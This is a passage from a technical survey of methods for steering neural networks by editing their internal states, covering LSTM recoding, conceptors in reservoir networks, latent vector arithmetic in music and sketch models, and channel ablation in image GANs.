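| Ordinary LSTM | 126.60 ± 4.06 |
| Recoding with surprisal | 125.33 ± 1.32 |
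| Recoding with uncertainty, units switched off at random | 138.02 ± 2.79 |
| Recoding with uncertainty, separate output layers | 138.54 ± 4.24 |

The gain from surprisal was not statistically significant, and recoding with uncertainty made the model clearly worse. Learned and predicted step sizes did not beat the best fixed ones. The uncertainty models were also slow, processing fewer than 70 words per second even with a single sample, compared with 406 for the ordinary LSTM.

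Ulmer then separated the correction's direct effect from its effect on training. Switching surprisal recoding off after training raised perplexity by 0.78, and adding it to a finished ordinary LSTM lowered perplexity by 0.65, so the direct effect was very small. Switching off the uncertainty correction based on random units left perplexity at 138.01. Most of the damage was therefore in the weights the network had learned while recoding was active.

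Making a model more confident also does not make it more accurate. Readers tend to misparse "The horse raced past the barn fell" until the last word. Correcting the state at "horse" in this sentence reduced the model's uncertainty but made its prediction worse. An uncertainty signal, like the classifier's own best guess, reinforces what the model already favours.

The surprisal signal has a different problem. The thesis defines it as $\delta = o^{-o} - 1$, where $o$ is the probability of the actual next word, and states that reducing it makes that word more likely. This is true only when $o$ is above $1/e$, or about 0.37. Below that, the signal shrinks as the word becomes less likely, from 0.26 at $o = 0.1$ to 0.05 at $o = 0.01$, so the correction would make an unlikely word even less likely. A perplexity of 126 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.008, far below $1/e$. In the thesis's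 example sentences, however, the next word became more likely after recoding or stayed as likely as before, so the program may have used a different formula from the printed one.

Ulmer's corrections also faded sooner than those of Giulianelli and colleagues. After a correction at a single word, the difference from the uncorrected model shrank as the sentence continued, and in many sentences it was negligible. Ulmer also repeated the original experiment with supplied labels and found no significant change in perplexity. This is consistent with better verb agreement, because choosing correctly between "suggest" and "suggests" affects only a few words in a text, while perplexity averages over all of them.

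### Conceptors

Jaeger's method starts from the observation that different inputs drive a recurrent network into different regions of its state space. If a filter keeps the state within the region associated with one input, the network should behave as it did under that input. The method uses neither a classifier nor an error on individual words.

The networks are reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with random connections. Jaeger feeds a signal, such as a sine wave, into the reservoir and records the state $h$ (which he writes as $x$) over many time steps. The correlation matrix $R$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over these steps. Its principal axes are the directions in which the states spread, and the value $\sigma_i$ for axis $i$ is the mean squared activation along it, which equals the variance if the mean is zero.

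A conceptor is the matrix $C$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Ch \rVert^2 + a^{-2} \lVert C \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert C \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $C$. The first term is small if $C$ leaves the recorded states unchanged, and the second is small if $C$ is close to zero. The number $a$, the aperture, sets the balance between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(I - C)R = a^{-2}C$, and therefore

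$$C = R(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

This matrix has the same main axes as $R$. Along axis $i$ it multiplies the state by

$$s_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i + a^{-2}}$$

Consider a strong direction with $\sigma = 1$ and a weak one with $\sigma = 0.01$:

| Aperture $a$ | Factor for the strong direction | Factor for the weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
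| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At $a = 3$, the filter reduces a state's value along the strong direction from 0.8 to 0.72 and its value along the weak one from 0.2 to 0.017. At $a = 100$, it leaves both values almost unchanged. Jaeger took the name "aperture" from photography, since a wider aperture lets more of the signal through.

A projection keeps some directions entirely and deletes the rest, so the experimenter has to choose which to keep. This is easy for a random pattern that repeats every five steps, because the reservoir visits only five states, and the conceptor approaches the projection onto the space they span as the aperture increases. A sine wave whose period is not a whole number of steps produces some activity in every direction, most of it tiny, and the conceptor damps each direction more strongly the weaker its activity.

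Before a reservoir can reproduce a signal unaided, Jaeger has to store the signal in it. A linear regression computes new internal weights $W$ under which the state alone has the same effect as the state and the input had together. The same weights store several signals at once. Without a filter, the reservoir then runs unpredictably, because nothing determines which signal it should produce. Inserting the conceptor $C^j$ of signal $j$ into the loop selects that signal:

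$$h_{t+1} = C^j \tanh(W h_t + b)$$

Storing the signals changes the weights, but a conceptor can then select among them without changing the weights again. Using the same conceptor $C^j$ throughout a run has the same effect on the loop as replacing $W$ with $WC^j$, but one can also switch conceptors during a run.

### Recalling and blending signals

In the basic experiment, a reservoir of 100 units stored two sine waves with periods of about 8.83 and 9.83 steps, a random pattern of period five and a slight variation of that pattern. With the matching conceptor in the loop, the network reproduced each signal from a random starting state. The mean squared errors were 0.000033 and 0.000014 for the sine waves and 0.0040 and 0.0019 for the random patterns, which are small compared with the mean square of 0.5 for a sine wave of amplitude 1. The conceptors could therefore separate signals that are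 nearly alike.

Jaeger also mixed conceptors, running the reservoir with $(1-\mu)C^1 + \mu C^2$, where $C^1$ and $C^2$ belong to the two sine waves, and increasing $\mu$ from −2 to 3. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two conceptors, and values outside that range extrapolate. The network produced approximate sine waves throughout, with periods from about 7.5 to 11.9 steps, a range 4.4 times as wide as the gap between the two stored periods. Changing the speed of the wave is a demanding test because it requires changing the activity that generates the signal, which rescaling the output can't do.

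The mixtures were less predictable for the two random patterns. Extrapolation exaggerated the differences between the patterns, but no simple rule described the resulting shapes, and reservoirs with different random connections produced different shapes. The mixing weight controls how far the network moves from a stored pattern, but the network's dynamics largely determine its output there.

The aperture matters most for fragile signals. Jaeger stored four chaotic signals in a reservoir of 500 units and judged the reproductions by eye. The best apertures were between 630 and 1,000. The signal lost detail when the aperture was too small, and the network became over-excited when it was too large. One can find a good aperture without knowing the original signal by measuring the share of the network's activity that the conceptor removes at each step. In these tests, the reproduction was best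 where this share reached its minimum.

*Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014), an informal introduction to the method, describes the largest demonstration. A network of 1,000 units stored 15 human movements, each recorded as 61 simultaneous signals, from one short example of each. Blending one conceptor into the next over one simulated second produced smooth transitions between movements. The evidence for this is a video, and the paper reports no error measurements.

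### Combining conceptors with AND, OR and NOT

Jaeger also defines logical operations on conceptors. NOT is $I - C$, which passes the directions that $C$ blocks. OR adds the two correlation matrices and computes a conceptor (with aperture 1) from the sum, which is roughly like pooling both sets of states. AND follows from the other two, since "A and B" means "not (not A or not B)".

Along an axis that two conceptors share, these operations reduce to arithmetic. If one conceptor multiplies the state by 0.9 and the other by 0.5, NOT turns the 0.9 into 0.1. The underlying values of $\sigma$ are 9 and 1, so OR gives $10/11$, or 0.91. AND gives $1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.5 - 1)$, or 0.47. OR therefore passes slightly more than the larger of the two factors, and AND passes slightly less than the smaller.

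Many laws of ordinary logic also hold for conceptors, such as double negation and the freedom to swap the order of the arguments. The distributive law does not hold, and neither does the rule that "A or A" is simply A. For example, combining a conceptor of factor 0.5 with itself by OR gives a conceptor of factor 0.67.

Jaeger uses these operations to store signals one after another. The OR of all conceptors so far describes the occupied part of the state space, and its NOT describes the free part, where Jaeger stores only what is new about the next signal. A reservoir of 100 units received 16 signals in this way. Three were exact repeats and took up no additional space. The network was about 99 per cent full when the last signal arrived and could not reproduce it, but the earlier signals remained intact.

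The same matrices can also be used to classify states without changing them. In a test with recordings of nine Japanese speakers, Jaeger computed one conceptor per speaker from the states of a ten-unit reservoir and measured how well the states for a new recording fitted each conceptor. This method misidentified an average of 8.4 of 370 recordings across 50 random reservoirs. Using a second conceptor for each speaker, built with NOT and OR to represent "none of the other eight speakers", reduced the average to 5.9 errors, and combining both conceptors reduced it to 3.4. Established methods made between 4 and 10 errors.

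### Letting the network find its own filter

In the recall experiments, Jaeger chose which conceptor to insert, just as Giulianelli and colleagues chose the label. A further experiment removed this choice. It began with $C = 0$ and fed the reservoir 30 steps of a stored signal as a cue. At every step, a small learning rate $\lambda$ moved $C$ down the gradient of the same cost as before:

$$C \leftarrow C + \lambda\left[(h - Ch)h^\top - a^{-2}C\right]$$

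After the cue ended, the reservoir ran for another 10,000 steps with $C$ in the loop, and the updates continued. In a network of 200 units with five stored signals, the average error fell from about 40 per cent of the signal's standard deviation just after the cue to about 8 per cent at the end, even though Jaeger was adding noise as strong as the signal.

Like Ulmer's uncertainty signal, this process reinforces whatever is already dominant in the state. That helped here because the cue had brought the state close to a signal the network could already produce, so strengthening the dominant directions removed noise. But a language model halfway through a misleading sentence may give the wrong continuation a higher probability, and reinforcing that prediction makes the error worse.

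*Adaptive control of recurrent neural networks using conceptors* (2024) applies the same cost function to networks in which each unit keeps a fixed share of its previous activation, both when the networks receive an input and when they run freely.

### One correction or a constant filter

Giulianelli and colleagues add a correction to the state once, then let the network run without further intervention. A conceptor instead multiplies parts of the state by factors between 0 and 1, so it can only weaken them, and the network has to rebuild the signal from what remains. Jaeger's reservoirs can do this because their stored weights can already continue every signal.

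This is a serious limitation for a property with two values, such as grammatical number. Suppose an LSTM codes number along a single axis, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and its other activations average zero and do not depend on number. A few gradient steps can move a state from one side of zero to the other, whereas a filter can shrink −1 towards zero but cannot make it positive. The singular and plural states would also have the same conceptor, because $R$ is built from products of activations, and a product stays the same when both factors change sign.

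The constant filter works better when something keeps disturbing the state. At an aperture of 3 in the table above, each pass through the filter reduces stray activity along the weak direction about twelvefold. After a single correction, only the rest of the network determines whether the change grows or fades. Timing also matters less for the filter. The network encodes grammatical number one way at the subject and another way a word later, so a direction learned at one position may be wrong at the next. A conceptor built from a whole run covers the states at every moment of the run, but it also preserves everything else those states have in common. It therefore selects an entire pattern of behaviour, whereas the classifier's gradient can change the number of a verb and leave the rest of the sentence almost unchanged.

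## Adding vectors to the state or latent code of a recurrent network

Giulianelli and colleagues computed a new correction for every sentence while the network was reading it. Other researchers chose their vectors before the network produced any output. Some optimised a vector for a single sentence, while others calculated one from groups of examples so that they could apply it to many inputs.

### One vector for one sentence

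Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, asked whether there is always some vector that makes a finished language model write a given sentence. They trained two-layer LSTMs on news text, froze the weights and added the same vector $z'$ to the state at every time step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1} + z',\, x_t), \quad h_0 = z'$$

Here $h$ contains the hidden states and memory cells of both layers, a total of 4,096 numbers with 1,024 units per layer. To test shorter vectors, they optimised a vector $z$ with fewer entries and expanded it with a fixed random matrix, so that $z' = W_z z$. They also tried vectors longer than the state. The model splits such a $z$ into pieces and recombines them at each step according to its current state, so the added vector is no longer constant.

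For a target sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the optimisation looks for

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z)$$

This is the usual training objective of a language model, except that only $z$ changes. Subramani and colleagues then used the model to generate text from $\hat{z}$ alone, keeping the five most probable partial sentences at each step.

The repeated additions build up in the memory cells. If a unit's forget gate stays at $f$, the accumulated amount approaches $f/(1-f)$ times the added value. This is nine times the added value at $f = 0.9$ and equal to it at $f = 0.5$.

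The test used 100 news sentences from outside the training data, with ten random starting points for each. The table shows the percentage that models trained on 50 million sentences reproduced exactly. (The printed formula for this measure counts matching tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. But the reported values are lower than the share of tokens before the first error, so they are almost certainly percentages of whole sentences.)

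| Units per layer | Size of the state | $z$ with 512 entries | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,024 | 33.5 | 64.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 36.5 | 51.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 51.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 99.0 | 94.5 |

In each model, recovery improves most when the vector reaches the size of the state, and enlarging it further helps little or not at all. Recovery also depends on the quality of the language model as well as its size. When Subramani and colleagues trained the smallest model on 10 million sentences instead of 50 million, a vector of 1,024 entries recovered only 28.5 per cent of the sentences.

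Longer sentences were harder to recover. In most settings, recovery fell to zero beyond about 30 tokens, although the largest model still recovered at least 80 per cent of long sentences when the vector had 4,096 entries or more. After one wrong token, the models rarely produced another correct one. Subramani and colleagues suggest that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a complex sentence. But thirty tokens from their vocabulary of 20,234 take only about 430 bits to specify, and even a vector of 1,024 32-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits. The difficulty must therefore lie in finding a vector that makes the frozen network produce the right tokens in the right order.

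The medium and large models recovered sentences from TED talks almost perfectly, although they were trained on news. The large model also recovered many short sequences of random tokens, but its performance dropped quickly beyond 25 tokens. The method therefore relies partly on what the model has learned about which words are likely to follow one another.

These results show that an added vector can make a frozen LSTM produce almost any sentence of moderate length. They are much weaker evidence of control in the ordinary sense, because the experimenter must already have the sentence to find its vector. Subramani and colleagues did not test whether the vectors of related sentences, such as two polite ones, have anything in common, or whether a point between two vectors produces a sensible sentence. Searches from different starting points often found different vectors that worked about equally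 well for the same sentence, so a sentence has no single location in this space.

The vectors were also hard to find. Subramani and colleagues used nonlinear conjugate gradient, a method that bases each step partly on the previous ones. With Adam, the standard optimiser for training networks, the recovered sentences scored at most 1 BLEU point out of 100. They concluded that a simple encoder was unlikely to produce suitable vectors without further work. Subramani later applied the same kind of optimisation to the transformer GPT-2 and called the results steering vectors.

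### Attribute vectors for melodies

A reusable vector has to capture what many examples share. Roberts, Engel and colleagues (2018), in *A Hierarchical Latent Vector Model for Learning Long-Term Structure in Music*, calculated such vectors by subtracting mean latent codes, a method that researchers also used to alter faces in images and the style of image captions. Their network, MusicVAE, is a variational autoencoder built from LSTMs. An autoencoder is an encoder–decoder that learns to reproduce its input. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each entry of the code, and the network draws the code at random from that range:

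$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A penalty during training pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution. This leaves fewer gaps between the codes of real melodies, so an edited code is more likely to decode into something musical.

MusicVAE has a code of 512 numbers, and its decoder is designed to keep using the code throughout a long melody. A "conductor" LSTM turns the code into 16 vectors, one for each bar, and a second LSTM writes the 16 time steps of each bar from that bar's vector. The second LSTM starts over at every bar, so information from outside the bar can reach it only through the conductor. On 16-bar melodies, this decoder reproduced 81.2 per cent of the time steps correctly, compared with 62.0 per cent for an ordinary LSTM decoder that received the code only in its initial state.

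Roberts and colleagues defined five attributes that a program can measure directly from the notes:

- the share of notes that lie on the white keys of a piano
- note density, the number of notes that start per time step
- the average interval between consecutive notes
- two measures of syncopation, one for sixteenth notes and one for eighth notes, which count notes that start off the beat with no note just before them

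They measured these attributes in 370,000 training melodies and sorted the melodies by each attribute in turn. The attribute vector is the mean code of the top quarter minus the mean code of the bottom quarter:

$$v = \bar{z}_{\text{top}} - \bar{z}_{\text{bottom}}$$

Adding $v$ to the mean code of the sparsest melodies gives the mean code of the densest ones. Adding $v$ to a code midway between these two means overshoots the dense mean by half of $v$.

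Roberts and colleagues drew 256 random codes, added or subtracted each of the five vectors, decoded the results and measured the average percentage change in all five attributes. Every vector consistently changed its own attribute in the intended direction, with few side effects on the others, though increasing note density did reduce eighth-note syncopation.

Roberts and colleagues attribute such side effects mainly to overlap between the definitions, and a rough calculation supports this. A note counts towards eighth-note syncopation only if no note starts at either of the two preceding time steps. If notes started at random, both steps would be empty 56 per cent of the time at a density of 0.25, but only 25 per cent of the time at a density of 0.5. Even a perfect density vector would therefore reduce this measure of syncopation, unless it also rearranged the rhythm to compensate.

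The subtraction puts every average difference between dense and sparse melodies into the vector, including differences that nobody measured, so such a test can reveal only some of the side effects. If most dense melodies in the collection were also high-pitched, for example, the density vector would raise the pitch. The five attributes would not reflect this change, because they cover intervals and scale but not overall pitch. Roberts and colleagues also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much any edit of that size would disturb the other attributes.

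The code also does not determine the individual notes, because the decoder samples them. Decoding the same edited code several times gave melodies of similar character with different notes. The vectors control statistical properties of a melody. This is looser control than recovering a sentence word for word, but the same vector works for many melodies.

*Flat Latent Manifolds for Human-machine Co-creation of Music* (2022) tests whether the effect is gradual by multiplying an attribute vector by a random factor between −1 and 1 and correlating the factor with the measured attribute. Its autoencoder achieved higher correlations than the previous state of the art, and replacing the standard normal distribution of codes with a more flexible one raised them further. The test excludes any edited code that falls outside the usual range on any axis, so it does not cover the large edits most likely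 to go wrong.

### Adding a body to a drawing of a cat's head

In *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, Ha and Eck (2017) had already done similar arithmetic with Sketch-RNN, a recurrent autoencoder that treats a drawing as a sequence of pen movements. Each element of the sequence gives the horizontal and vertical distance to the next point and the pen's state (drawing, lifted or finished). The latent code, a vector of 128 numbers, sets the decoder's initial state and is part of the decoder's input at every step, so an edit to the code affects the whole drawing.

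Ha and Eck encoded a drawing of a whole pig and one of a pig's head, and subtracted the second code from the first. They added the difference, which should represent a body, to the code of a cat's head:

$$z_{\text{cat's head}} + (z_{\text{whole pig}} - z_{\text{pig's head}})$$

The decoder drew a whole cat. The opposite subtraction removed the body from a drawing of a whole pig. The evidence is a set of example drawings, with no reported success rate.

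These difference vectors come from single drawings instead of averages over thousands, so they also contain the peculiarities of the two pigs. The decoder probably keeps some of these peculiarities out of its drawings. When Ha and Eck gave a model trained only on cats a drawing of a three-eyed cat, it drew a cat with two eyes, and when they gave it a toothbrush, it drew something toothbrush-shaped with cat-like features. A decoder that corrects its input so strongly may draw a normal cat even from an inaccurate code. Adding random vectors of the same length to the code of the cat's head would test this.

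### Replacing one word of a command

In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) predicted the exact output that an edit should produce. They trained an encoder–decoder on SCAN, an artificial task in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left, turn left, jump. The encoder was a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), which is simpler than an LSTM and has only one state vector. It had 100 units, and the decoder received no information about the command except the encoder's final state. The network translated 98.47 per cent of the test commands without error.

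Soulos and colleagues tried to write this final state $e$ as a sum with one term per word. Each word has a vector $f$, and each position has a vector $r$, which they call its role. The approximation is

$$e \approx W \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i + b$$

The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$, so the same word contributes a different vector in each role. With 100 entries in $f$ and 50 in $r$, each word contributes a vector of 5,000 products. The matrix $W$ reduces the sum of these vectors to the 100 numbers of the state.

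It is difficult to know which roles the network uses. When Soulos and colleagues numbered the words from left to right and replaced the real state with the resulting approximation, the decoder produced the correct output for only 6.68 per cent of commands. They therefore trained a second network to assign the roles, choosing from up to 50. With the roles it learned, the decoder was correct 94.83 per cent of the time. The best hand-designed scheme, which identified each word by its two neighbours, reached 44.00 per cent.

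The second network used only 16 roles, and by inspecting its choices Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that predicted every role correctly in 98.7 per cent of commands. According to these rules, "jump opposite left" has "jump" in role 46, "opposite" in role 2 and "left" in role 26. In "jump around left", "jump" keeps role 46, but "around" takes role 3 and "left" moves to role 22. To change the first command into the second, the experimenter therefore has to edit two words:

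$$e' = e + W\left[f_{\text{around}} \otimes r_3 - f_{\text{opposite}} \otimes r_2 + f_{\text{left}} \otimes (r_{22} - r_{26})\right]$$

The decoder should now alternate left turns and jumps until it has completed a circle, instead of turning twice and jumping once. The paper prints three pairs of turn and jump for this command, but a full circle of quarter turns takes four. Simply subtracting "opposite" and adding "around" would have kept "left" in a role that does not fit the new command.

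Some replacements leave all the roles unchanged. In "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", both "run" and its replacement "look" have role 11. After this replacement, the decoder still produced three rounds of turning right and jumping, but ended with "turn left, look" twice instead of "turn left, run" twice. Soulos and colleagues also made several replacements in a row on the same state and report high accuracy even for long series. They did not replace "and" or "after", because these words change the roles of many others.

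Random edits of the same size are less necessary as a control here, because a random vector would almost never produce one particular sequence of a dozen actions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the decoder uses the separate terms of the sum, but it applies to an artificial language with strict rules. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence of such structure in four networks that encode ordinary English sentences. One of them, Skip-thought, was approximated slightly better by a sum that ignored word positions than by one with learned roles.

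### Positions stored as magnitudes

A sum of word-and-position vectors is easy to edit, but separating its parts can be hard. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs of different sizes to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. During repetition, each output became the next input. The smallest networks repeated 95 to 97 per cent of the sequences correctly, and the others repeated all of them.

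Csordás and colleagues first supposed that the network stores the symbol at each position in a separate subspace, a set of directions that holds nothing else. They trained a rotation of the final state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. To change a symbol, they replaced the coordinates for its position with those from a run on another sequence. When this failed in the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, which a network could use to look up what follows the symbol it has just produced. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

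| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the subspace of a position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Copy the subspaces of pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Add a difference scaled by position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The idea for the successful edit in the last row came from the gates. A GRU computes its state as

$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot n_t$$

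where $n_t$ is the new content and the update gate $u_t$ sets how much of it replaces the old state. In the network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed abruptly at different positions, which reserved some units for each symbol. In the network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together. Each new symbol therefore entered the same units as the previous ones, but at a smaller scale.

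A code with two units shows how this can work. Represent the symbols A, B, C and D by the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, and multiply the first symbol of a sequence by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16. The factor of 0.4 comes from a toy model that Csordás and colleagues built to illustrate the code. The sequence B, A, C becomes

$$h = (0, 1) + 0.4\,(1, 0) + 0.16\,(-1, 0) = (0.24, 1)$$

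The network reads the state by outputting the symbol whose vector matches it best, which is B. It then receives B as its next input and subtracts B's vector from the state, leaving $(0.24, 0)$. The best match is now A, and subtracting 0.4 times A leaves $(-0.16, 0)$, which gives C. This works for any sequence as long as the factor is below 0.5, because the scaled vectors of all later symbols then add up to a vector shorter than the current symbol's.

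Suppose we want to change the second symbol from A to D. The edit has to use the scale of the second position:

| Edit | State before the first output | Before the second | Before the third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.24, 1) | (0.24, 0) | (−0.16, 0) | B, A, C |
| Add 0.4 (D − A) | (−0.16, 0.6) | (−0.16, −0.4) | (−0.16, 0) | B, D, C |
| Add D − A | (−0.76, 0) | (0.24, 0) | (−0.16, 0) | C, A, C |

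At full strength, the difference vector changes the first symbol from B to C and leaves the second unchanged. Shortening the vector moves its effect to another position, whereas shortening an attribute vector in MusicVAE should weaken its effect. Copying a single unit from another run does not work either, because the first unit's value of 0.24 is the sum of 0.4 from the second symbol and −0.16 from the third.

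For the real networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $E$ for every symbol and a scale $s_j$ for every position $j$:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \quad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

Each unit has its own values of $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$, and the term $g\gamma^j$ allows the scale to shrink by a constant factor per position. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which rules out this shrinking, success in the 64-unit networks fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

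The rows of the success table are not strictly comparable, because the test with one subspace per position changed about half the symbols at once, while the other two tests changed only one. But this difference cannot explain the failure in small networks. A sequence has five symbols on average, so a method that succeeded 87 per cent of the time on each of two or three changes would still get about 70 per cent of the sequences right, not zero.

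Two probes failed in the same way as copying. For 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the final state in 1 per cent of cases, and a probe with a hidden layer did so in 4 per cent. A third probe, which repeatedly identified the strongest symbol and subtracted it at the learned scale, succeeded in 97 per cent. This code depends on feeding outputs back as inputs. When networks of the same size had to repeat the sequence without receiving their own outputs as inputs, they stored pairs in separate subspaces, and copying those subspaces worked in 95 per cent of cases.

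### How far the magnitude code counts against directions

Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode every concept as a direction. A single clear exception is enough to refute that claim, but not the weaker claim that networks encode many concepts this way. The larger GRUs in the same experiment did give each position its own subspace.

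Even the small networks have a direction for each symbol, and the successful edit adds a difference vector, as in MusicVAE. The magnitude code is a special case of the sum that Soulos and colleagues fitted, with the scales $s_j$ as the position vectors. The state is a sum of parts, but no linear readout can isolate one position, because all the positions share the same directions. An experimenter who knows the scales can steer such a network by addition, but searching for a separate direction for each position will find nothing and may lead to the wrong conclusion that the network does not store the information.

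In large networks, with 512 or 1,024 units, adding a scaled difference worked in about 95 per cent of cases, although these networks use separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the subspaces because each unit has its own scale and the gates close one after another. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the network uses the code the edit was based on. The evidence that the small networks use magnitudes is stronger because the linear edits failed there.

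The magnitude code suits a small network because it can store thirty symbols in nine positions with only 30 directions at different scales, while a separate direction for each symbol in each position would require 270. But the "network can read the symbols only in order, so the code is useful for little besides repetition. Csordás and colleagues expect other gated networks such as LSTMs to benefit from the same code, and they think large language models may face similar pressure to compress what they store, but they tested neither.

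## Switching units off and on in convolutional networks

The effect of an edit is easier to see in a network that handles images. Because a channel's grid roughly lines up with the picture, an experimenter can check which objects the channel responds to. Image generators suit such tests especially well because each edit produces a new picture. Many are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train the generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Neither network receives labels for the objects in the photographs.

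### Making a generator forget windows

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a GAN called DCGAN on about 3 million photographs of bedrooms. To find out whether the generator represents windows separately from the rest of the room, they drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated images. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a position lies inside a box from the activations in the second-highest convolutional layer. The regression gave 200 channels a positive weight. They generated new images with these channels intact and with all 200 removed at every position.

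The edited generator mostly stopped drawing windows. Some disappeared, and others turned into similar-looking objects, such as doors and mirrors. The room layouts stayed much the same, but the images looked worse. The evidence is a row of examples, with no count of windows and no comparison with removing 200 other channels.

The selection rule was also loose. A channel needs only a slightly positive weight to be included, and among channels that have nothing to do with windows, about half would get one by chance. Some of the lost image quality may therefore come from channels that the experiment had no reason to remove. (The same paper also did arithmetic on latent codes, which changes the generator's input instead of its channels.)

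### Matching channels to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of test into a general procedure. (The first author is David Bau, not the Anthony Bau who edited translation models.) They studied Progressive GANs that generate images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each network was trained on one type of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. They made most of their edits in the fourth layer, which has 512 channels of 8 by 8 positions, so each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

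Instead of drawing boxes by hand, they used a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel of an image with the object it shows. For a channel $u$ and an object class $c$, they enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the image, marked the pixels where the activation exceeded a threshold $t$, and compared the marked area with the area $s_c(x)$ that the segmentation model labelled as $c$. The score is the intersection of the two areas divided by their union, averaged over many random codes $z$:

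$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\lvert (r_u^{\uparrow} > t) \wedge s_c(x) \rvert}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\lvert (r_u^{\uparrow} > t) \vee s_c(x) \rvert}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged grid. The threshold is the one that makes the marked area most informative about the class. If a channel marks 300 pixels, trees cover 400 and the two areas share 200, the score is $200/500 = 0.4$. Real channels score lower. One channel in a dining-room generator matched tables of many shapes, colours and viewpoints with a score of 0.34.

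Channels that matched objects were most common in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and the last layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Often, many channels matched the same object. In the fourth layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 channels matched sofas.

### Measuring the effect on an object's area

A match is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues then forced channels off and on. To switch off a set of channels $U$ at positions $P$, they set the activations there to zero. To switch the set on, they set each channel to a constant $k$, its mean activation where the object is present. Let $x_a$ be the image after switching off (ablation) and $x_i$ the image after switching on (insertion). The average causal effect is the difference in the area that the object covers:

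$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

They divided the difference between the two areas by the object's usual area, so that rare and common objects can be compared. For example, if doors normally cover 2 per cent of the image, but cover 5 per cent after insertion and 0.5 per cent after ablation, the effect is $(5 - 0.5)/2 = 2.25$.

Objects usually depend on several channels, and there are far too many sets of 20 to test them all. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each channel a degree of intervention $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. A partial ablation replaces the activations $r$ with $(1-\alpha) \odot r$, and a partial insertion replaces them with $\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r$. Gradient descent then looks for

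$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\right)$$

where the second term keeps the intervention small. The search starts from the overlap scores, and at the end only the 20 channels with the largest $\alpha$ remain in the set. De Cao and colleagues later searched an LSTM with the same kind of mixture, but they also learned the values to insert.

### Removing trees and adding doors

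In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 channels per object erased most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects a scene requires, such as chairs in a conference room. But they always switched off 20 channels, so an object might also remain because other channels can still draw it. This is plausible too, since the living-room generator has 65 sofa channels.

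The area measure can also overstate success. In some scenes, paintings replaced the windows, much as DCGAN had replaced them with doors and mirrors. The segmentation model counts such a window as removed, even though a similar object has taken its place.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a generator of church images, switching off the 20 channels that best matched trees removed 53.3 per cent of tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed intact, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed these hidden details. The pictures alone cannot establish this, because about ten later layers process the edited activations and could have filled the gap with a plausible wall only after the edit.

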